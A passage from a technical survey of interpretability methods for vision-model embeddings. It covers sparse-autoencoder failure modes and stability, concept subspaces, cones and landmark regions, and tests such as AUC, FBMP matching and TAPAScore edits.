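A hard cutoff can also make rare latents unreliable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested TopK SAEs on the language model GPT-2 by rewording texts without changing their meaning. As k rose from 32 to 128, the chance that a rare latent stayed active after rewording fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, although reconstruction improved. Rare latents tend to sit just above the cutoff, where a small change in the input can move another latent into the top k in their place. In a vision model, a rare latent could plausibly be active for one crop of a photograph and inactive for another.

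### When sparsity distorts the concepts

An SAE that reconstructs embeddings well can still have a misleading dictionary. One common fault is feature splitting. A small dictionary may have one latent for dogs, while a larger one has latents for spaniels, poodles and terriers but none for dogs in general. This is harmless for someone interested in breeds, but it hides a model's reliance on the general concept. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that when a dictionary is doubled in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts.

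Feature absorption is harder to notice. For example, a "bird" latent might be active for herons, gulls and woodpeckers but not for ducks, because a "duck" latent is active for them instead. Someone who looks only at the photographs with the highest activations would see only birds and would trust the latent.

The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. If a duck photograph contains one unit of "bird" and one unit of "duck" at right angles, two separate latents represent it with a total activation of 2. A single latent of length one that points halfway between them reconstructs the photograph equally well with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) reproduced absorption with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they were independent, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. They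 also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

Composition merges independent concepts into one latent. The standard example is a latent for red triangles instead of one for red and one for triangles. In the waterbird classifier, a "duck on water" latent would be particularly unhelpful, because its effect on the classifier's score could come from the duck or the water.

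Dead latents are not active on any photograph, so there are no examples from which to interpret them. A latent might start with weights that respond only to images unlike any in the collection, and training does not correct it because it is never active. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) found that at least 5% of the latents in their TopK SAEs were dead.

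Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, come in two forms. Bussmann and colleagues nest the dictionary. Training adds up the reconstruction errors for several sizes,

Σₘ ‖z − ẑₘ‖²

where ẑₘ uses only the first m latents. If "bird" is among the first 100 latents and "duck" is not, the first 100 have to reconstruct ducks without the "duck" latent, so "bird" has to stay active on them. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, this reduced absorption and composition at a small cost in reconstruction.

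Zaigrajew and colleagues instead train Matryoshka SAEs, which nest the number of active latents, k. They sum the errors for k = 1, 2, 4 and so on, which is meant to avoid both shrinkage and the rigidity of a single k. On CLIP, a TopK SAE with 95% of its activations at zero left 17% of the variance in the embeddings unexplained, while a ReLU SAE with 65% at zero left 0.4%. One of the Matryoshka SAEs, with 83% at zero and under 1% of its latents dead, left 0.7%. It is a good compromise if one can accept more active latents per image than in the TopK SAE.

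### What SAEs have found in vision models

In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on 600,000 embeddings from each of four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, which learns by predicting images and text piece by piece. In all four, the SAEs reconstructed the embeddings better than semi-NMF did at the same sparsity, and BatchTopK did slightly better than TopK and JumpReLU.

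Almost all the frequently used latents were active only for images or only for text. But many of their directions barely distinguish images from text, so this split doesn't show that the models represent a pictured surfboard and the word "surfboard" in unrelated ways. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute the split to the cutoff for counting a latent as active. If images have slightly higher dot products with a direction than captions do, only images may pass the cutoff. The model may therefore use a direction for both even if the SAE's latent is active for only one. Papadimitriou and colleagues also found image and text latents that have similar directions and are active for matching images and captions, such as one for pictures of surfboards and several for descriptions of surfing.

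Individual latents can be very specific. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, found a CLIP latent that responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest latent they found for DINOv2 also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but its strongest responses in ImageNet were to lamps. Stevens and colleagues suggest that CLIP learned about countries from captions. Fel and colleagues found DINOv2 latents for the shadows of dogs, for the edges of petals, and for barbers but not their customers.

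Such examples are easy to select from thousands of latents, so counts are more informative. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) checked whether the ImageNet classes that activate a latent make up a complete broader category, such as whales or woodwind instruments. Across all 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 of the 491,520 SAE latents (about 0.1%) matched a category almost perfectly, compared with 6 of an equal number of random directions and none of the original neurons. The other latents may be meaningful too, because the test does not credit latents for textures, colours or parts.

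### The monosemanticity score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a score that needs no categories. It measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. Let aₙ be the latent's activation on image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let sₙₘ be the cosine between the embeddings of images n and m in a separate encoder, here DINOv2. The monosemanticity score is

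MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. Suppose a latent has activation 1 on two photographs of koalas, whose cosine is 0.9, and 0.5 on a photograph of a ruler, whose cosine with each koala is 0.1. The score is (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. Without the ruler it would be 0.9.

To check the score against human judgement, the researchers showed people two sets of images and asked which was more focused on one thing. People agreed with the score in 82.8% of 1,000 questions. Agreement was 57% when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

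In CLIP, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best latent in an SAE of the same width scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of SAE. With 64 times as many latents as neurons, the best score reached 1.00. Gains were similar in SigLIP, AIMv2 and WebSSL, which was trained without text. Matryoshka SAEs mostly had higher best scores than BatchTopK SAEs but explained 2 or 3 percentage points less of the variance. Allowing fewer active latents also raised scores but worsened reconstruction. The SAE explained 75% of the variance with 50 active latents per image, 67% with 20 and 31% with one.

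Part of the gap between neurons and latents comes from how the score is calculated. An ordinary neuron has some activation on nearly every image, so its score is close to the average similarity of all images, regardless of what the images that activate it most have in common. A latent that is active on only two near-identical photographs scores almost 1. Latents that respond to a narrow range of images therefore tend to score high, whether or not they represent a concept. The score also does not reliably separate trained SAEs from untrained ones.

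### Does a dictionary reveal the model's own concepts?

Researchers often treat an SAE's latents as the concepts the model uses. This is correct only if four conditions hold. The model must represent its concepts as directions, with only a few active in each image. The sparsest accurate dictionary must consist of those directions. Training must find that dictionary rather than one of the many others that are almost as good. The later layers must use those directions.

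Absorption is a direct counterexample to the assumption about sparsity. Chanin and colleagues knew the true directions in their artificial data, but the SAE learned a sparser set that mixed them. The best-known objection, though, concerns training. If the dictionary were a property of the model, two SAEs that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, should find the same directions.

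Often they don't. To measure stability, researchers pair each direction in one dictionary with a different one in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest average cosine. Fel and colleagues obtained these results for DINOv2 with dictionaries of 2,000 directions:

| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 |
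| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

Fel and colleagues interpret a stability of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half the concepts survive a new run and the rest are replaced. The average alone can't confirm this, because it would also be about 0.5 if every direction had turned by 60 degrees. Papadimitriou and colleagues found a lower stability of 0.16 for SigLIP 2, across five SAEs with 4,096 latents each.

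In reply to the objection, they argue that the unstable latents hardly matter for reconstruction. The 512 latents with the highest average activation account for about 99% of all activation and have a stability of 0.92. These latents include concepts such as "red" and "two women". The most active latents also stayed much the same when the ratio of images to text in the training data varied from 5:1 to 1:5.

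This is a good reply for someone who wants to know what most of an embedding consists of, but it is less reassuring for someone looking for hidden flaws in a model. Papadimitriou and colleagues note that many of the rarely active latents represent coherent things, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts. A latent for a watermark that appears in one photograph in a thousand would probably be rarely active too, and a second run might miss it.

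The relaxed archetypal SAE in the table is an attempt to make training itself more stable. Fel and colleagues define its dictionary as

D = VC + Λ

where C contains the centres of 32,000 k-means clusters of real embeddings. Each row of V contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, and Λ is a small correction. Every direction is therefore close to a weighted average of cluster centres and cannot point far away from the data.

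Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that archetypal SAEs are stable because of their starting point. Every run begins with the same cluster centres as its dictionary, so the dictionaries are identical before training and stay similar. They tested this on DINOv2 embeddings of rabbit photographs, using a distance that is zero for identical dictionaries. Ordinary TopK SAEs with random starting points ended 0.433 apart and archetypal SAEs 0.243 apart. When ordinary SAEs started from the cluster centres too, they ended only 0.068 apart and reconstructed better than the archetypal ones. In a language model, archetypal SAEs with random starting points converged more slowly than ordinary ones.

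They also point out that cosines overstate agreement unless one first subtracts the average embedding. On DINOv2, the average cosine between different cluster centres was 0.30 before this correction and about zero after it. The published code for archetypal SAEs omits the correction, although Fel and colleagues describe one in their paper.

The vision experiment covered only one class of images and one set of training settings, but the comparison with a shared starting point is convincing. The 0.927 in the table is not evidence that independent runs discover the same concepts. Archetypal SAEs may have other advantages. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and tested whether single latents could detect each object. Archetypal SAEs were about 95% accurate, and TopK SAEs were about 82% accurate. Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether the constraint has benefits of this kind.

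Other changes to training may help more. *Aligned Training* (2026), by the same two researchers, ties each latent's reading direction more closely to its writing direction and reports better agreement between seeds in a language model. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that stability rose with more training data for k = 64 and k = 128 but stayed near zero for k = 256. It also reports that statistics from a single run could predict which latents would reappear. Given one stable and one unstable latent, these statistics ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. Researchers therefore might not need to train many SAEs to find out which latents to trust. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training, by contrast, does not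 guarantee the same latents in every run.

Two dictionaries may also describe the same subspace with different axes. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent had a counterpart in the other runs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. Removing latents from the stable group harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many from the unstable group. The unstable directions differed from run to run but together spanned similar subspaces. If a model represented hue in a plane, for example, one SAE might learn red and green as its axes and another orange and blue, and both pairs would describe the same plane.

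These subspaces are large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so we learn little about any particular concept from finding the same subspace twice. The evidence also comes from a language model. Still, it suggests that a latent isn't necessarily noise just because it fails to reappear.

It is reasonable to claim that the data and the training objective, rather than chance, largely determine the directions of frequently active latents. But agreement between runs cannot rule out an error they all share. Absorption and composition lower the training loss, so every seed may produce the same "duck on water" latent even if the classifier represents ducks and water separately and uses only one of them.

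## Concepts that need several dimensions or a region

A single direction can represent how much water a photograph contains, but not its hue, because hue does not run from less to more. Suppose a model represents hue on a circle, with red at (1, 0), yellow at (0, 1), green at (−1, 0), blue at (0, −1) and grey in the middle. The direction (1, 0) separates red from green but gives yellow, blue and grey the same value, zero. A CAV for "colourful" also fails if the colourful photographs cover all hues equally, because their average embedding is then the grey point and the difference in means is zero. With both dimensions, the angle gives the hue and the distance from the centre gives the colourfulness.

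Pose also needs more than one dimension, because an object that turns through 360 degrees returns to its starting pose, while repeated steps along one direction never return to the starting point. Dog breeds have no natural order. If three breeds differ equally from one another, their average embeddings form an equilateral triangle, which needs two dimensions.

The number of dimensions a concept needs also depends on the task. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, show that one dimension can be enough to classify any number of values. For example, if spaniels are at position 1 on a line, poodles at 2 and terriers at 3, a classifier can give breed j the score 2jc − j², where c is the position of the photograph. A photograph of a poodle (c = 2) scores 4 for poodle and 3 for both spaniel and terrier,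 so the classifier picks the right breed. If the score must instead be one fixed number for the right breed and another for all wrong ones, k concepts with n values each need at least 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions. Ten concepts with 20 values each would then need at least 191 dimensions instead of ten.

Uselis and colleagues also examined trained CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models. Concepts with an order, such as size or position, took up at most four dimensions and often no more than two, while unordered concepts took up more.

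### Measuring and comparing subspaces

A concept subspace consists of all weighted sums of several directions. The usual way to store it is a matrix U whose r columns have length one and stand at right angles to each other. Multiplying an embedding z by P = UUᵀ gives its projection, the closest point in the subspace. The share of z that the subspace captures is

‖Uᵀz‖² / ‖z‖²

With one column, this is the squared cosine. For z = (2, 1, 2), the first coordinate alone captures 4/9 of the squared length, and the first two together capture 5/9. For a collection of images, the share of variance captured is the same ratio, computed from the totals after subtracting the average embedding from each image's embedding.

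Every subspace passes through the origin, but a concept may be represented away from it. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, therefore focuses on affine subspaces, which are subspaces shifted from the origin.

Principal angles compare two subspaces A and B. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in A and any direction in B. The second is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to the pair already chosen, and so on until the smaller subspace has no directions left. Moreira, Marinho and colleagues (2026), in *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings*, add up the squared cosines of these angles and divide by the number of dimensions of A:

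inclusion of A in B = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + …) / r_A

The inclusion of A in B is 1 exactly when B contains A. If "spaniel" is a line inside a "dog" plane, the inclusion of spaniel in dog is 1, and the inclusion of dog in spaniel is 0.5. Moreira and colleagues trained text embeddings to nest this way, so their results don't show whether concepts in vision models nest without such training.

### Building a subspace from images

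The simplest method is to apply PCA to the embeddings of images that share a concept. PCA subtracts the average embedding and keeps the directions along which the embeddings vary most. The resulting subspace describes how the images differ, but it may miss what they have in common. In a set of dog photographs, for example, the subtracted average contains much of what makes them all dogs.

One can find a subspace for breed by averaging the embeddings of each breed and applying PCA to the averages. Differences in pose and background largely cancel out if every breed appears in similar poses and places. With n breeds, the subspace has at most n − 1 dimensions.

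Nizan, Shrout and Tal (2025), in *Concept Retrieval*, start from a single image and find the concepts by looking at its neighbours in embedding space:

1. Collect all images whose embeddings are similar enough to that of the query image.
2. For each neighbour, compute its similarity to all the others and fit two bell curves to the results. Pick the neighbour whose curves are furthest apart, as long as the query falls under the curve for high similarity.
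3. Keep the images that very probably belong under that curve, and apply PCA to them. Use the smallest number of components that captures 25% of their variance.
4. Project the query onto this subspace and retrieve the images closest to the projection.
5. Subtract the subspace from the embeddings that match the concept best, and repeat to find another concept.

One of the subspaces represented "a dog jumping for a frisbee". Moving along its first component changed the height of the jump, moving along the second changed the dog's breed, and moving along the third changed the distance from the camera. The subspace is useful for retrieving varied examples, but its second component is not a general direction for breed.

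Sparse subspace clustering finds several subspaces at once. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2022) applies it to the embeddings that a convolutional network computes at each location in an image. The method writes each embedding as a weighted sum of as few of the others as possible. An embedding in a plane needs only two others from the same plane, but usually more from outside it, so the weights show which embeddings belong together. After removing outliers, the method groups embeddings that appear in each other's sums and applies PCA to each group to get a basis for its subspace. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) likewise clusters embeddings and describes each cluster by its main directions.

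Vielhaben and colleagues compared five such subspaces with single PCA directions on photographs of basketball. The subspaces matched shirts, heads, the ball and the floor or walls of the gym. The PCA directions were often incoherent, split colourful shirts between several concepts and missed the ball. But the comparison was visual and covered a few classes. It also changed both the grouping method and the number of dimensions, so it does not show which made the difference.

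### Building a subspace from words

One can also use CLIP to build a subspace from text. In *Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection*, Yun, Ha and colleagues (2025) write prompts that name different values of an attribute, such as "a photo of a person with brown hair" and "an image of a blond child". They subtract the text embeddings in pairs and apply PCA to the differences. Subtraction cancels whatever the prompts share, including any constant offset between text and image embeddings, and PCA reduces the noise from the prompts' wording. Projecting an image embedding onto the resulting subspace keeps the attribute, and subtracting the projection removes it.

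Yun and colleagues typically use 8 to 32 dimensions to keep an attribute and 32 to 384 to remove one. Removal takes more dimensions because any trace of the attribute outside the removed subspace stays in the embedding. But 384 dimensions would be half of a 768-dimensional embedding, so removing that many may also discard much other information.

Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2023), in *Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models*, addressed this problem by telling the method what to leave alone. They embedded nouns, adjectives, verbs and adverbs from the dictionary database WordNet with CLIP. For adjectives, which mostly describe appearance, they looked for the subspace W that maximises

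(1 − λ)‖WᵀX₁‖² − λ(‖WᵀX₂‖² + ‖WᵀX₃‖² + ‖WᵀX₄‖²)

where X₁ contains the embeddings of the adjectives, the other matrices contain those of the other word classes, and λ sets how strongly to avoid them. The solution is the leading eigenvectors of (1 − λ)X₁X₁ᵀ − λ(X₂X₂ᵀ + X₃X₃ᵀ + X₄X₄ᵀ), so it needs no iterative training. With λ = 0 and centred data, this is ordinary PCA on the adjectives. Because CLIP embeddings lie on a sphere, and projection would move them off it, the researchers flatten the sphere around the average embedding, find the subspace there and map the result back.

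Classifying images in the learned subspaces raised CLIP's accuracy on 14 of 15 datasets. Removing the adjective subspace from a prompt stopped an image generator from imitating artists' styles. Removing a narrower subspace, built from 830 artists' names, blocked the style of Qi Baishi, who was not among them, and still let users describe appearances with adjectives. This suggests the subspace captured something about artists in general, though the evidence is limited to a few generated pictures.

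### Why more dimensions always capture more

Adding a dimension to a subspace never reduces the share of an embedding it captures. If embeddings vary equally in all 768 dimensions, a random ten-dimensional subspace captures 10/768 of the variance on average, or 1.3%. A concept subspace is of interest only if it captures more than a random subspace of the same size.

Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, so a randomly oriented subspace is too weak a baseline. Suppose ten of the 768 dimensions hold 40% of the variance. A randomly oriented ten-dimensional subspace would still capture only 1.3% on average, while the top ten principal components computed from a few hundred randomly chosen photographs would capture nearly 40%. A "water" subspace that captures 30% would therefore far exceed the random baseline, yet capture less variance than a subspace that has nothing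 to do with water.

A fair control for a concept subspace has the same number of dimensions and captures about the same share of variance in a general collection of photographs. One way to get such controls is to shuffle the concept labels among the images, rerun the whole procedure many times and keep the runs that match. Uselis and colleagues instead rescaled the embeddings to have equal variance in every direction before measuring how well a sum of concept vectors explained them. Their random baseline still scored 0.12 to 0.42, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for trained models.

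Classification accuracy needs a control too. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, found that random subspaces of a speech model retained a good deal of information about which speech sound was being made, but little about who was speaking. A random subspace may therefore be enough to reach an accuracy for one concept that would be impressive for another.

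### Choosing the number of dimensions

Larger subspaces keep their advantage on held-out images, because adding a dimension can't reduce the share captured on new images either. The 25% rule of Nizan and colleagues has a related weakness, because the number of dimensions it gives depends on how the variance is spread out, whether or not the concept causes that variance.

Accuracy on held-out images is a better guide, because it can level off or fall as dimensions are added. Naowarat and colleagues use one set of data to estimate the subspace, another to train a classifier within it, and a third to test the classifier. They measure how well the classifier recovers the concept inside the subspace (retention) and how well another recovers it from what remains outside (leakage). To choose the rank of a breed subspace, one could repeat this with 1, 2, 4, 8 and more dimensions, with matched controls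 at each size. The best choice is the smallest size beyond which the advantage over the controls stops growing. One should then check the result on a further set of images, because the test images were used to make the choice.

The choice of held-out images also matters. Naowarat and colleagues estimated a 40-dimensional subspace for speaker identity from 40 speakers. It was almost ideal for those speakers and much worse for new ones. Estimating a subspace of the same size from 1,172 speakers helped only a little. Adding dimensions, up to 700, steadily improved retention and leakage, but the subspace also captured more information about speech sounds. A subspace for dog breeds should likewise be tested on breeds that were not used to estimate it.

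Researchers should also hold out whole kinds of images. Sonthalia and colleagues conclude that many vision models learn the same concept several times, once for each kind of image. A five-dimensional "water" subspace may therefore be a collection of separate directions for lakes, puddles, rain and other cases. It can still be useful, but it may fail on kinds of images that were left out, such as wet carpets.

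A subspace that passes these tests may not be the only one that does. In the language model BERT, Naowarat and colleagues found two different subspaces from which a classifier could read a person's gender equally well. Much of the gender information also remained outside one of them. High accuracy within a subspace is therefore weak evidence that it is the model's representation of the concept.

### Concept cones

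A subspace allows negative amounts of a concept such as "duck", whereas a concept cone allows only sums with non-negative weights:

a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ, with every aᵢ ≥ 0

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* argues that SAEs and concept bottleneck models both describe embeddings with such cones. A concept bottleneck model scores concepts chosen by people, then predicts the category from those scores. Both methods use non-negative scores by design, so their common use of cones does not establish that vision models themselves represent concepts this way.

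The experiments test whether an SAE's cone contains the directions of a concept bottleneck model, and they illustrate the trap described above. For DINOv2 on ImageNet, the cone of a random SAE covered 87% of the squared length of those directions, while that of a trained SAE covered 1%. Random directions point everywhere, so their cone can cover almost any direction. But the trained SAE was far better at predicting the concept scores of individual images, explaining 77% of their variance, compared with 27% for the random one.

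A cone and a signed direction differ on the negative side. If a concept is a cone, forbidding negative weights should hardly worsen the reconstruction of new images, and pushing an embedding past zero should produce nothing recognisable. If it is a signed direction, the negative side should have its own meaning, as with dark and bright. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on DINOv2 and found pairs of latents with opposite directions that represent opposite poles of one feature. This favours signed directions for some concepts. But a cone that contains both d and −d also contains the whole line through them, so cones are a distinct alternative only if such pairs are excluded. Where amounts can't be negative, a cone is the linear view with weights restricted to zero or above.

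### Regions around landmarks

The Minkowski representation hypothesis, which Fel and colleagues propose for DINOv2, departs further from the linear view. It holds that concepts are landmarks in embedding space, or regions around them, and that each patch embedding is a sum of a few points:

x = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₛ

Each point is a weighted average of the landmarks in one group, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For a patch that shows a rabbit, one point might come from a group of animals, another from a group of image positions and a third from a group of depths. The possible averages of each group fill a convex region with landmarks at its corners, and adding these regions together gives a Minkowski sum. Unlike a cone, this sum is bounded, so an embedding can represent "rabbit" only up to a maximum strength.

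The theoretical argument is based on the transformer's attention heads. For each patch, a head computes a weighted average of vectors from all the patches, with weights that sum to 1, and the layer adds up the outputs of its heads. This sum of averages has the required structure, but the vectors being averaged change from image to image. The argument therefore supports separate regions for each image and does not show that all images share the same landmarks. Other parts of the transformer also add to the embedding.

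Fel and colleagues report three observations from ImageNet:

- Straight lines between patch embeddings quickly move away from real embeddings, while paths through neighbouring embeddings stay close to them.
- About ten landmarks per image reconstruct its patches at least as well as the SAE does.
- The landmarks form groups that tend to be active together.

These observations support the proposal less than they seem to. A sum of convex regions is convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The lines in the experiment can leave the region only if embeddings use different groups of landmarks or fill the region unevenly. The reconstruction result shows that the patches of one image occupy few dimensions, but not that landmarks bound them. Ten landmarks span at most nine dimensions around their average, so nine principal components fitted to the same image would reconstruct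 its patches at least as well. The SAE's latents also showed little sign of separate groups of landmarks. Fel and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, note that other geometries could produce the same patterns, and treat the proposal as a working hypothesis.

Fel and colleagues make the testable prediction that steering should reach a maximum. Moving an embedding towards a landmark should strengthen the concept until the embedding reaches it, and moving further should only take the embedding away from real ones. Under the linear view, a longer step should keep strengthening the concept. They suggest that this maximum could explain why steering with SAE latents often stops working or reverses at high strengths. However, the nonlinear layers after the steered one could cause the same plateau. With a one-layer head, the score would change at a constant rate as the step grows, so there would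 be no plateau under either view.

A better test would compare steps from different starting points. Suppose the landmarks for coat colour are brown at (0, 0), white at (4, 0) and black at (0, 4). Turning a brown rabbit black takes a step of (0, 4), and turning a white one black takes a step of (−4, 4), which points 45 degrees away. The linear view requires both steps to lie along the same line. Sonthalia and colleagues measured weak transfer of directions, which fits the landmark view but fits separate directions for each kind of image equally well. A two-dimensional subspace would also contain both steps. So to support regions over subspaces, researchers would have to show that real embeddings rarely lie beyond the landmarks, and that steps aimed at a landmark work better on new images than equally long steps along a fixed direction.

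Even if the hypothesis is true, the embeddings alone don't determine the groups of landmarks. For example, a rectangle is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical line segment, but it is also the sum of the same vertical segment and two shorter horizontal ones, which can be chosen in infinitely many ways. Fel and colleagues suggest using the attention weights and the outputs of individual heads to narrow down the possible groups.

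### The case for the linear view

Uselis and colleagues offer a reason to expect linear structure. A classifier trained on some combinations of concepts, such as a cat on a person, should also work on rare ones, such as a person on a cat. For two-valued concepts, they prove that linear classifiers trained in the standard way can do this reliably only if each embedding is a sum of one vector per concept. The difference between a concept's two vectors must also be at right angles to the differences for other concepts. The proof assumes that linear classifiers succeed and give the same predictions after retraining on other combinations, so it is better as an explanation of linear structure than as evidence that models have it. It also does not require a concept with many values to lie on one line.

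The measurements partly fit this picture. In trained models, the average cosine between difference vectors was about 0.54 within a concept and about 0.1 between concepts. In an untrained model, the average between concepts was 0.32, so training seems to separate concepts. Models whose embeddings were closer to a sum of concept vectors also classified unseen combinations more accurately. But that sum explained only about half of the rescaled variance, so the embeddings may contain much other structure.

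If vision models encoded all concepts linearly, nonlinear probes should do little better than linear ones. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that this was true for a supervised ResNet-50, but that nonlinear probes were clearly better for DINO models. This suggests that some information in DINO is not in linear form, which makes DINO a sensible place to look for regions, although the result does not favour regions over circles or other curved shapes. A linear probe's success is also weak evidence by itself that a concept is encoded linearly, because, as *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out, a linear probe can read almost any smooth quantity from enough random nonlinear features.

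## Testing whether a direction stands for its concept

Suppose an SVM or an SAE yields a direction that someone labels "water". The easiest way to test the label is to check whether photographs with water score higher along the direction than photographs without it. But a direction for ducks would also pass this test if most of the ducks are on lakes. To rule that out, one can change only the water in a photograph and measure whether the score changes. Testing whether the classifier uses the direction requires a separate experiment that intervenes on the embedding. Directions that do well on one of these tests often do badly on another.

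### Detecting the concept

A common measure of detection is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random image with the concept has a higher dot product with the direction than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Zaigrajew and colleagues use AUC in SwordBench, which compares 16 ways of computing a CAV from the final embeddings of CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP. With DINOv2, the average AUC across 39 facial attributes in CelebA was 0.88 for the linear SVM and 0.83 for the difference in means.

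Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested whether nonlinear probes detect concepts better. One was an SVM with a curved boundary, and the other was TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to classify rows of numbers. Both also reached 0.88. They report no significant difference between these probes and the two best linear methods, the linear SVM and logistic regression, but three of their twelve comparisons on CelebA do show one. On the skin-lesion dataset ISIC they had only four concepts, too few for their statistical test to give a p-value below 0.125. The safer conclusion is that a straight boundary loses very little accuracy on these attributes. This is weak evidence that the model itself represents them linearly.

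For an SAE, one first has to find out which latents correspond to a concept. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, match latents to attributes that people have annotated, such as "striped breast" in photographs of birds. They treat a latent as on for an image if its activation is above zero, and as off otherwise. Precision P is the share of images with the latent on that have the attribute. Recall R is the share of images with the attribute for which the latent is on. A single score combines them:

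F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1 this is the F1 score, which weights both equally. With β = 0.5, precision counts for more.

Choosing the one latent with the highest F1 score works badly if the SAE has split an attribute between several latents. Klotz and colleagues therefore developed Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), which builds a small group of latents:

1. Pick the latent that best fits the images with the attribute, usually by F0.5.
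2. Cross off the images on which that latent is on.
3. Pick the latent that best fits the remaining images with the attribute, and add it to the group. The group counts as on whenever any of its latents is on.
4. Repeat until another latent would no longer raise the group's F1 score, or the group reaches its maximum size.

Here is an example with six images, where 1 means that the attribute is present or the latent is on:

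| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Image 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped breast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Latent B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Latent A has the highest F1 score, 0.89, so one-to-one matching picks it despite its error on image 5. FBMP with F0.5 picks latent B first, because B scores 0.94 while A and C each score 0.83. That leaves only image 4, so FBMP picks latent C next, which now scores 0.56. Latent A scores only 0.24 because it is also on for four other images. Together, B and C cover exactly the four striped birds, for an F1 score of 1. If FBMP had used F1 to pick latents, it would have picked A first, covered all four birds and stopped at 0.89.

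FBMP matched annotations better than single latents did for every type of SAE tested. When FBMP could use up to 20 latents per attribute, it needed no more than five for half of the 312 bird attributes. Klotz and colleagues recommend using at most three. But all the SAEs trained on CLIP embeddings performed well below linear probes trained on the same embeddings, so the embeddings contain information about these attributes that the matched latents don't capture.

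A larger dictionary also makes a chance match more likely. The matching score of an SAE with random weights rose steadily as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

The correction does not remove matches caused by concepts occurring together. In one SAE, the four images that most strongly activated the latent matched to "sports ball" all showed tennis, but one had no visible ball. The annotations can also make a good latent score badly. Latents matched to "orange upperparts" responded to orange birds, several of which were orange only underneath. These latents might represent "orange" well but have scored badly because the annotators had divided birds into parts.

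### Changing one attribute of an image

Testing whether a direction stands for balls or for tennis requires pairs of images that differ only in the ball. Klotz and colleagues made two sets of such pairs with an image-editing model, Flux2. In synCUB, which has 2,933 pairs, the model changes one attribute of a bird, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, guided by a photograph of another bird with the new attribute. In synCOCO, which has 2,534 pairs and covers 79 kinds of object, the model removes all objects of one kind from an everyday scene, such as the umbrellas from a street. SynCOCO contains no additions, because inserting an object, such as a car where a table used to be, would often produce an absurd picture.

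Some of the edits are flawed. People checked every pair in synCOCO, but in synCUB they checked only those a classifier had flagged. When they later reviewed a sample of unflagged synCUB pairs, they rejected about 11%.

The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) measures how the matched latents respond to these edits. For each pair, δ is 1 if the group of latents for an attribute switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. Averaging δ over all pairs gives Δ_add for the attributes that the edits add and Δ_rem for those they remove, and

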